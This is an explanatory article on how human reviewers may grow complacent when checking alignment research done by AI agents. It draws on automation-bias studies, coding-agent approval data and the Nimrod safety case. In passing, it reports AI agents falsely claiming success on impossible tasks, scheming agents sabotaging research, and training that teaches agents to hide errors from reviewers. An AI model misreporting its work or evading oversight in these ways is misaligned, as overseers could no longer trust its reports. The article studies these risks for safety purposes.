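# Reviewer complacency in AI-automated alignment research

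## How AI systems do alignment research and where humans check it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It produces evaluations, which test how a model behaves, for instance whether it lies under pressure or helps with a harmful request, and training methods, which are meant to change that behaviour. It also produces interpretability findings, which describe what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Safety arguments draw on all of these to make the case that a particular system is safe enough to use.

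Human researchers used to do nearly all alignment research. AI systems now do a growing share, and several developers plan to give most of it to research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and report the results with little human help. People would check the agents' work. The danger is that these reviewers become complacent, meaning that they check less than the agents' real error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because the agents have worked well so far. They may then approve a wrong result. This can happen even when the agent was not trying to deceive anyone, in which case the wrong result is an honest error.

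### Why developers want to automate it

The main reason for automating alignment research is a shortage of labour. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), an estimated 100 or so people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many did by 2025. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes one feedback loop in which capable AI systems speed up the making of more capable systems, and another in which they speed up the work of making such systems safe. He fears that the first loop could run on fast AI labour while the second is still limited by a small number of slow humans.

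Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for automating alignment research. Anthropic wrote in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes more important so that safety research can keep pace. In its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI named help with alignment as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, and added that it could not assume alignment and safety would keep up.

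The plan goes back to at least 2022, when the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed that the field aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Carlsmith describes this as AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues for aiming there first because building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher and then have its help, and if they could not, the researcher might be the only route. In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then co-leads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" their stated goal.

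Carlsmith acknowledges a circularity in using AI for alignment research. An AI capable enough to help much with safety could also do great harm, so its developers need to align it fairly well before they can safely use it to make further progress on alignment.

### One generation studies the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sketch how such a programme might run. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their sketch is a composite of several published proposals. They treat AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. The current one is Agent N and its successor is Agent N+1. One turn of the loop goes like this:

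1. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1.
2. The results feed an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, given all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
3. The developer decides whether the assessment is good enough. It has to show a low risk. It also has to be calibrated: among systems to which such assessments give a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% should turn out to scheme.
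4. If the assessment passes, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce and helps to assess Agent N+2.

The whole process depends on Agent 0 not scheming. The hope is that each later step in capability is small enough for Agent N to do the work of aligning Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A wrong approval therefore releases a system that may be unsafe and puts it to work on the evidence about Agent N+2.

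The human role in the research loop changes as automation advances. At an early stage, agents optimise models against alignment metrics, generate test environments or watch another model's outputs for misbehaviour. Humans choose the targets and do most of the interpreting. They judge whether a result would hold outside the experiment, whether a better score reflects better behaviour or only better test performance, and whether the experiments are broad enough. They also make the overall judgement, sometimes informally. Bowkis and colleagues note that this can take the form of a staff survey, and cite one that Anthropic described in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6.

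At a later stage, the agents invent new lines of research and the metrics for them. They also assemble more and more of the safety assessment, using concepts that may be unfamiliar to humans. Humans set the high-level direction, allocate resources and evaluate finished work. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a research grant. Funders read the final report but are not present when researchers decide which runs to leave out.

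### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much a reviewer can do from that position depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people may still do it well. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, though hardly anyone could specify exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, shows about whether a far more capable model is scheming.

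"Systematically" is the important word in that definition. A second and a third reviewer would catch many of the errors that one reviewer misses at random, but not the errors that fall in a blind spot they all share.

Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than research that makes AI more capable. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes something and tries again, and the benchmark measures roughly what the researcher wants. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a deployed model would take harmful actions, but cannot safely find out by giving a powerful model the chance to take them. Alignment researchers therefore measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, and someone has to judge how well each proxy reflects the property of interest. Work that looks clear-cut also involves fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that attacks a model to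 find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of the field. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that improves a clear metric, "normal science" with experiments and testable predictions, and conceptual research, where people can only think hard about the question. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which humans have a fairly good record of evaluating. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith has good grounds to be confident that a reviewer can confirm that an experiment ran as described and that the statistics are right. The same reviewer may still have no reliable way to check what the result implies for a stronger model.

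### Where humans check

Humans can review the research at four points. First, they can read the code to see whether the program does what the write-up describes. Second, they can examine the experimental design and ask whether the experiment could have come out the other way if the claim were false. Third, they can ask whether the conclusion follows from the results and how far it extends. Fourth, they can assess all the results together, judging how much they support one another and whether they rely on the same assumption. Code checks are the most clear-cut, and the later checks depend increasingly on judgement. Reviewers also face a large volume of work at every point. In an experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents produced far more training methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

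Plans for automation differ in which of these checks they keep. Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024), in *Automation collapse*, describe three levels and mention a fourth:

| Level | Who devises the safety method | What humans check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans, with AI systems filling in details | The method, and that the AI's details cannot compromise it |
| 2 | AI systems | Test results from the models that the method produces |
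| 3 | AI systems | The method and the reasoning behind it, as well as the test results |
| 4 | AI systems | Nothing; humans trust the AI systems to know when they are right |

The fourth level amounts to handover, where humans rely on AI research without checking it themselves. The three authors set it aside because it needs more capable systems than most automation plans start with. Leike's minimum viable product does not require handover, since humans may keep supervising an AI researcher that is as good as they are.

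Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue that level 2, where agents invent whatever they like and humans judge by results, saves less human effort than it seems to. Suppose an agent devises a training scheme and the resulting model passes every test. The humans still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed. They can look for one by working out what the agent did and why it should produce a safe model, but that is level 3. Otherwise they need an argument, made beforehand, that this agent, in this research environment, could not produce an unsafe model that passes these tests. Such an argument is in effect a safety method with the details left to the AI, which is level 1. Limiting how hard the agent can optimise against the tests does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the limit is tight enough.

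The authors do not mind ending up at level 1, where automation might still speed the work up a great deal. They ask developers to write the safety argument before they start and to scrutinize it as closely as any scheme designed by humans. Level 3 avoids the collapse, but people must then follow AI-written science, possibly including kinds of experiment that nobody has seen before. A commenter on the post added that even when the agents supply readable arguments, somebody needs a prior reason to think that a human's acceptance of those arguments is good evidence that they are sound.

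### How far automation has come

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems. Over the preceding six months, they had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

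OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise may not be due only to greater ability.

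These figures cover AI research in general, and they probably best reflect tasks with clear outcomes. OpenAI used an AI classifier for the success rates it reported in September and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The hard-to-supervise tasks are probably among those excluded.

The evidence from Anthropic is less complete. In September, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed that the public should be able to see how much of AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee the agents. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work. The evaluation organisation METR examined the company from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October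 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Agents may also be getting better at steering research, a fuzzy task. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects, and Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

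Transformer placed the examples it surveyed, such as agents that audit new models under supervision, at level 1 of the scale in *Automation collapse*. The experiment by Chen and colleagues already looks more like level 2, since the agents devised the training methods themselves and the methods were judged by their benchmark results. The agents also had to write a short paper on each method so that a person could follow it, which is a step towards level 3.

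### Three ways the plan can fail

Bowkis and colleagues separate three ways the loop can go wrong. The first is sabotage, where Agent 0 is scheming, the first assessment missed it, and the agent undermines the research. The second is that agents and humans together find no way to align Agent N+1, but the developers know this and can decline to deploy it. The third is undetected error. The research looks compelling and the assessment shows low risk, but they contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and the developer deploys Agent N+1, confident that it is safe. Complacent review matters most for this third failure, which can happen even if no agent is scheming.

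The distinction between honest error and deception is not always clear. Bowkis and colleagues' definition of scheming excludes isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An agent that does this may have no hidden long-term goal, but its report is hardly an honest error. Honest error is the narrower category and arguably harder to guard against, because a reviewer has no cover-up to find.

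In most sciences, a mistake that reviewers miss comes to light later, when work that builds on it fails. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an over-optimistic assessment, since it could be exposed by the deployment of a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues focus mostly on errors that a careful reviewer would miss. They only briefly discuss the pressure to rush through large amounts of AI-written work, which would make reviewers miss errors they would have caught by reading carefully.

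## Why checking lapses after a run of good results

A reviewer can stop looking for mistakes that she is able to find. Suppose a researcher starts by reading all the code behind an agent's experiments and rerunning each main result. The first twenty experiments hold up, so she reruns only the surprising ones. Later she reads the code only where the write-up is unclear, and by the hundredth experiment she reads the summary and approves it. She never decides to stop reviewing. Each cut in effort seems sensible given the results so far, and nobody tells her about any errors she has missed.

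Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of decline in checking since at least the early 1990s. Most of the evidence concerns people who monitor cockpit instruments, read medical images or approve code. Reviewing research is a different job, so the findings apply only where it resembles those jobs in relevant ways.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking too little, while automation bias means giving the machine's answer too much weight relative to other evidence. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, describes the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Most research in that field shows that people perform better overall with decision-support software, but they often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

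*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

In alignment research, an agent might report that a new training method makes a model more honest. A complacent reviewer never opens the transcripts, while a reviewer with automation bias opens them, finds several evasive answers, and dismisses them as noise because the agent concluded that the effect was solid. Extra time would help the complacent reviewer much more than the biased one.

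According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The nearest equivalent in alignment research is a report that an agent tested a model and found no misbehaviour, which is also the result a developer hopes for.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who looked at enough information to see that the automation was wrong and still made the error, so an activity log would show that they had checked. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traced both failings largely to people directing their attention away from a machine they expect to be right.

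### Steady automation and competing work

Early experimental evidence came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to notice those themselves.

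For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the varying one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the routine's reliability made no difference.

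The constant condition included people whose routine was constantly poor, so success alone may not explain the lapse. People also seem to pay less attention to a predictable machine than to an erratic one. For a reviewer, a long run of good results is both successful and predictable.

The single-task result matters more for how developers organise review. Participants monitored well when monitoring was their only task, but failed when they also had to steer and manage fuel. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, several tasks compete for their attention and they are at the end of a shift. A researcher who reviews agents' work between her own experiments is in much the same position. Setting aside time for review might therefore help more than urging reviewers to be careful,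 although a half-hour simulation cannot show how attention holds up over months.

### Whether experience and warnings protect reviewers

Some of the clearest numbers on expertise come from an experiment with 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI product was suggesting ratings, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

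| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Because all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion influenced them but not how much of that influence came from the good start. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than anyone would expect from an agent with an excellent record.

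A language model adds fluent, confident explanations to its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly. There is, however, evidence that the bias occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised controlled study in which physicians who made diagnoses with the help of an advanced language model showed a significant bias towards its answers, even when they were wrong.

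Expertise can reduce or increase reliance on technology. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites Goddard and colleagues for the finding that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. But greater familiarity with the technology can desensitise them, so that they doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate information. An alignment researcher who works with agents every day gains both kinds of experience. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

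The evidence on warnings is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* likewise reports little success from training people about the bias, prompting them to verify or exposing them to automation failures. Yet *Check the box!*, on AI in personnel selection, describes a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Both findings could be true if warnings work during an experiment and then wear off, but none of these sources settles whether they do.

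Accountability has somewhat better support. *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Two-person crews, however, were just as prone to the bias as people working alone.

Better automation does not solve the problem either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making people less able to detect the failures that remain. A more accurate research agent would still make fewer errors, and possibly fewer undetected ones. But a reviewer's skill at catching one agent's errors may not carry over to a more accurate agent, even if the errors are no harder to see.

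### How people check coding agents

Coding agents now provide much larger samples. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask users for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore also reported a controlled study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

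Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop may be because people stop reading after a run of harmless requests, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. More than four in five testers missed a dangerous command even early in a session, so a long run of harmless requests doesn't explain most of the failure.

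The testers had little at stake because they were not working in their own codebases. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it published the figures to support replacing permission requests with an automated check. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. Plans come up less often than commands, and a user can see at once whether a plan matches what she wanted.

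Experienced Claude Code users check fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Blockchain News reported figures, published by Anthropic in February 2026, on how often users let Claude Code approve all its own actions. New users do so in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share exceeds 40% by the time they reach 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces, describes users who stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed.

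This looks more like a change of method than plain neglect. Anthropic also cautioned, in a passage that The Greek Courier reprinted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Interruptions rise because users who approve each action can object at the prompt, while those who have switched the prompts off have to interrupt. But interrupting works only when something looks wrong while the agent is running, so it doesn't help a reviewer catch a research conclusion that is plausible but mistaken.

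### Approval of agents' code over time

The closest match to research review is the review of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a person reads before accepting. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

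Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. When the researchers pooled the reviews and sorted them into tenths by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The smaller rise is the safer figure because it compares the same people over time, whereas frequent reviewers may account for more of the last tenth.

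Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, down 22% from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues read this as a sign of habituation, arguing that someone who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on.

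Agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. They acknowledge that the rise in approval could be rational if the code improved. Some of their other findings count against a general explanation for the rise. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. Reviewers also did not become more lenient overall. In January they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same repositories. By June, approval of human pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents.

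This pattern gives some reason to doubt that reviewers will discount whatever an AI produces. In January they seemed to hold agents' work to a higher standard, or else the work was worse, but within half a year the gap in approval rates had reversed. Approval was still far from automatic. The most experienced reviewers approved the work in 42.4% of their reviews, and the rest ended in a request for changes or a comment without approval.

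The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog may explain this, with agents' requests waiting in a queue and then getting a shorter look. They could not measure how long anyone spent reading.

### What must hold for research reviewers

None of these people were reviewing alignment research. The simulator findings carry over only if review competes with other work, which it nearly always will, and if attention fades over weeks of reading papers and code as it did over minutes of watching a display. The second condition is far less certain.

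The clinical findings depend on people seeing the machine's answer before they form their own view. Reviewers of research usually do, since write-ups put the conclusion at the top. The findings also concern questions that the clinicians could often answer correctly. But on a hard-to-supervise task, even a fully attentive reviewer may approve a wrong conclusion, in which case reducing complacency would help little.

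Permission requests resemble research review least, because they call for quick decisions about single commands, many times a day. Reviewing a headline safety result is probably closer to judging one of Claude's plans, which users reject fairly often. Pull requests are closer still, because the reviewer reads finished work and decides whether others can build on it. But a failed test or a crash often exposes faulty code. If such feedback keeps code reviewers alert, the lapse could be worse in alignment research, where a false conclusion about a future model may cause no visible trouble for a long time.

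### When skipping the check is reasonable

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that people may rely too much on automation because of how they make decisions under uncertainty, even though "complacency" often seems the natural explanation. A reviewer may skip a check because, given what she knows, it doesn't seem worth her time.

Suppose a full check takes a reviewer 4 hours and finds any error that is there. If she approves a wrong result, she will later lose the equivalent of 100 hours to repeated work and damage to her reputation. If she thinks the probability that the result is wrong is *p*, she expects to lose 100 × *p* hours on average by skipping the check. Checking is therefore worth the 4 hours only if *p* is greater than 4%.

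The error may waste far more of everyone else's time. If later studies build on it and it ends up in a safety assessment, the total loss might be 10,000 hours. The same calculation then gives 4 ÷ 10,000, so checking is worthwhile for everyone together if *p* exceeds 0.04%.

Any result with a probability of error between 0.04% and 4% falls into the gap. Suppose the reviewer at first expects 10% of an agent's results to be wrong. She would lose 10 hours on average by skipping a check, so she checks. After a run of good results, she lowers her estimate to 1%. Skipping a check now saves her 4 hours and loses her only 1 on average, so she stops checking. But each time she skips a check, everyone together loses 100 hours on average. Her 1% estimate may be right, but she is still complacent in the sense that matters here, because she checks less than the stakes warrant.

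Real checks miss some errors, which makes them less worthwhile. If a full check catches only half of the errors, both thresholds double, to 8% for the reviewer and 0.08% for everyone. The reviewer's threshold also rises if a colleague reviews the result. If she expects the colleague to catch three-quarters of whatever she misses, her expected loss from a wrong result falls from 100 hours to 25, and her threshold rises to 16%. This may be one reason the two-person crews in the flight experiment did no better than individuals, though the experiment did not test this.

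High volume and deadlines also push reviewers to check less. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can make ten full checks. If agents send her 50 results a week, she can fully check ten and accept the rest unchecked, or spend 48 minutes on each. Her time is also worth more when other people are waiting. If every hour of checking holds up work worth two hours to her, a 4-hour check effectively counts as 8 hours, and her threshold rises from 4% to 8%. The pressure will grow if agents' output rises faster than checking speed.

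Once a reviewer checks less carefully, her estimate of the agent's error rate can fall below the true rate. Suppose 2% of an agent's results are wrong, so that full checks would find about two errors in every hundred results. If she skims and notices only a quarter of the errors, she will find one in every two hundred results, and the agent will seem to be wrong 0.5% of the time. That apparent improvement gives her a reason to skim faster, and she will then find even fewer errors. Planted errors can reveal the underestimate, because the person who planted them knows how many there were to find.

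Making reviewers answer for the errors they miss gives them more to lose and so lowers the threshold for checking, which fits the flight experiments on responsibility. But no individual can bear a loss of 10,000 hours, and some errors will surface only after the reviewer has changed jobs. An organisation that wants checks at the 0.04% level has to require them and provide the hours, because self-interest won't lead reviewers to check at that level.

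### The Nimrod safety case

The same lapse can affect a whole organisation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave wrote in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes, and that the fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic suppression system and that the crew could not reach.

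The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to operate. It was meant to find hazards such as this one before they killed anyone. Preparing it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted by the London Review of Books in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case missed the key dangers and that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

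In the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Drawing up the safety case therefore became essentially a paperwork exercise for people who already believed they knew the answer. They left hazards open, and both the client and its independent adviser accepted the work.

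Some of the Nimrod's design flaws were about as old as its flying record. Its thirty years of successful flights had therefore taken place with the hazard present, and could not show that it was absent. The record's main effect was to weaken the one exercise that could have uncovered the flaw without an accident.

The long record was only one cause among several. In a speech that Judiciary UK published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave also listed heavier use of the aircraft in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, the difficulty of maintaining an ageing fleet, funding cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, and the decision to outsource the safety case. Not every failing was an honest one, since the review's criticisms include "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". This example shows that a trusted record can leave a formal safety argument with little substance,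 but not how often that happens, because an accident inquiry starts from a failure.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his list, which includes excessive length, arguments written to confirm that a system was safe, and audits that examined the process instead of the product. An audit of the process could confirm that a team had held its meetings and signed its forms without checking where fuel might leak.

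## How well humans can judge alignment research

A reviewer who reads everything carefully can still approve a wrong result if she cannot recognise the mistake. She can rerun the test when an agent reports that a model gave fewer deceptive answers after training, but she has no test to run when the agent concludes that a far more capable model will also be honest. Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research humans can judge and how much danger the rest poses.

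### Carlsmith's hope for empirical work

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research, of which work graded by a number is the easiest to judge. He is also hopeful about work that resembles normal science. He argues that people have judged such science fairly well because experiments keep exposing ideas to new data, and because mathematics and logic let people check reasoning formally. Work is harder to judge in fields that lack one or the other. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

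By that standard, empirical alignment research does well. Researchers can observe a model's behaviour and its internals, change either, and repeat the experiment as fast as their computers allow. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. A sceptic can repeat the training with different data and see whether the effect persists.

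Carlsmith worries most about conceptual work, which he defines as work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could test its predictions. The definition covers descriptions of how a future AI might go wrong, overall safety strategies, and plans for supervising systems that nobody has built. The closest comparisons are philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on whether work is good even when they disagree about the answer. A developer who wants an AI to match the best human researchers mostly needs agreement about quality, but he thinks this agreement is too patchy to rely on.

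Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could give physicists who do not know string theory a capable AI that has never seen a recent string theory result, and test whether they can reach that result with its help. Success would be some evidence that people can supervise work beyond their own expertise. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where there is often no agreed answer to compare with. He also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Even a developer whose experiments are all sound therefore still depends on conceptual judgement, the kind Carlsmith trusts least.

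### Wentworth's worry about plausible but wrong work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks things will most likely go wrong through failures of this kind of judgement. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues against concentrating on AI systems that deliberately sabotage their developers. The path to disaster he considers typical involves "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

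In his account, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a proposal that looks good. The team cannot test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and its experience is with much weaker models. The company concludes that it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

Wentworth expects several obvious precautions to fail. The team might ask the AI to attack its own proposal, but arguments that satisfy the team are easier to find than a solution to the problem, so the AI is likely to find them first. Somebody might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, but that would not be evidence that the proposal works.

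An AI that produces slop could still help someone build a superintelligence. A developer can try out its ideas for making AI more capable, see within days whether they helped, and throw away the failures. The AI could therefore be very useful for improving capabilities even if most of its ideas about safety were wrong.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of the research that Wentworth criticised, replied that the post was a reasonable account of that research's limits. He still thought that preventing scheming AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale deserved a substantial share of AI safety effort. He also favoured separate work on getting useful research out of AI systems that are not scheming. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had really argued the central point, which is how likely scheming is compared with everything else. Wentworth's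 claim that slop is the most likely route to disaster therefore rests on his own judgement. The mechanism requires only a question on which convincing people is easier than being right, and a decision that has to be made before any test, so it does not depend on that claim being true.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers also make mistakes that their peers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will find AI mistakes harder to catch, partly because of how developers train the agents. If people rate an agent's reports and the developer trains it to earn higher ratings, this training teaches it to avoid only the errors that people notice.

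Suppose that of every 100 reports an agent writes, 10 contain an error that reviewers notice and another 10 contain an error they miss. Training then removes nine of the noticeable errors and none of the missed ones. The agent now gets 11 reports wrong instead of 20, but reviewers reject only 1 instead of 10, so it appears to have improved more than it has. The reviewers' catch rate, meaning the share of errors they find, has fallen from 50% to about 9%, even though they are as careful as before and the agent has not tried to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make the remaining errors increasingly hard to see.

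Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can see that it is being tested. A reviewer who knows about that mistake can easily look for it, but would find it much harder to notice that a model had recognised a test from subtle clues about who wrote it. This problem should shrink as reviewers learn an agent's habits, though a new model may bring new ones.

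More research means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers. One error can also spread. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, every later study that tries to improve scores on it inherits the flaw.

Finally, a future solution for very capable AI might rest on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. If reviewers cannot follow the argument for such a solution, they cannot find errors in it. Developers could refuse to rely on such arguments, but they might then have to give up a correct solution.

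Bowkis and colleagues offer these as reasons to expect a problem, without measuring its size. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some related evidence by comparing research proposals by language models with papers that human researchers later published. When experts reviewed both without knowing which was which, the AI proposals fell short least in presentation and most in expected success. A reviewer who treats polish as a sign of quality would therefore overrate them, but these experts noticed the weaker prospects despite the good presentation.

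### How far experienced researchers agree

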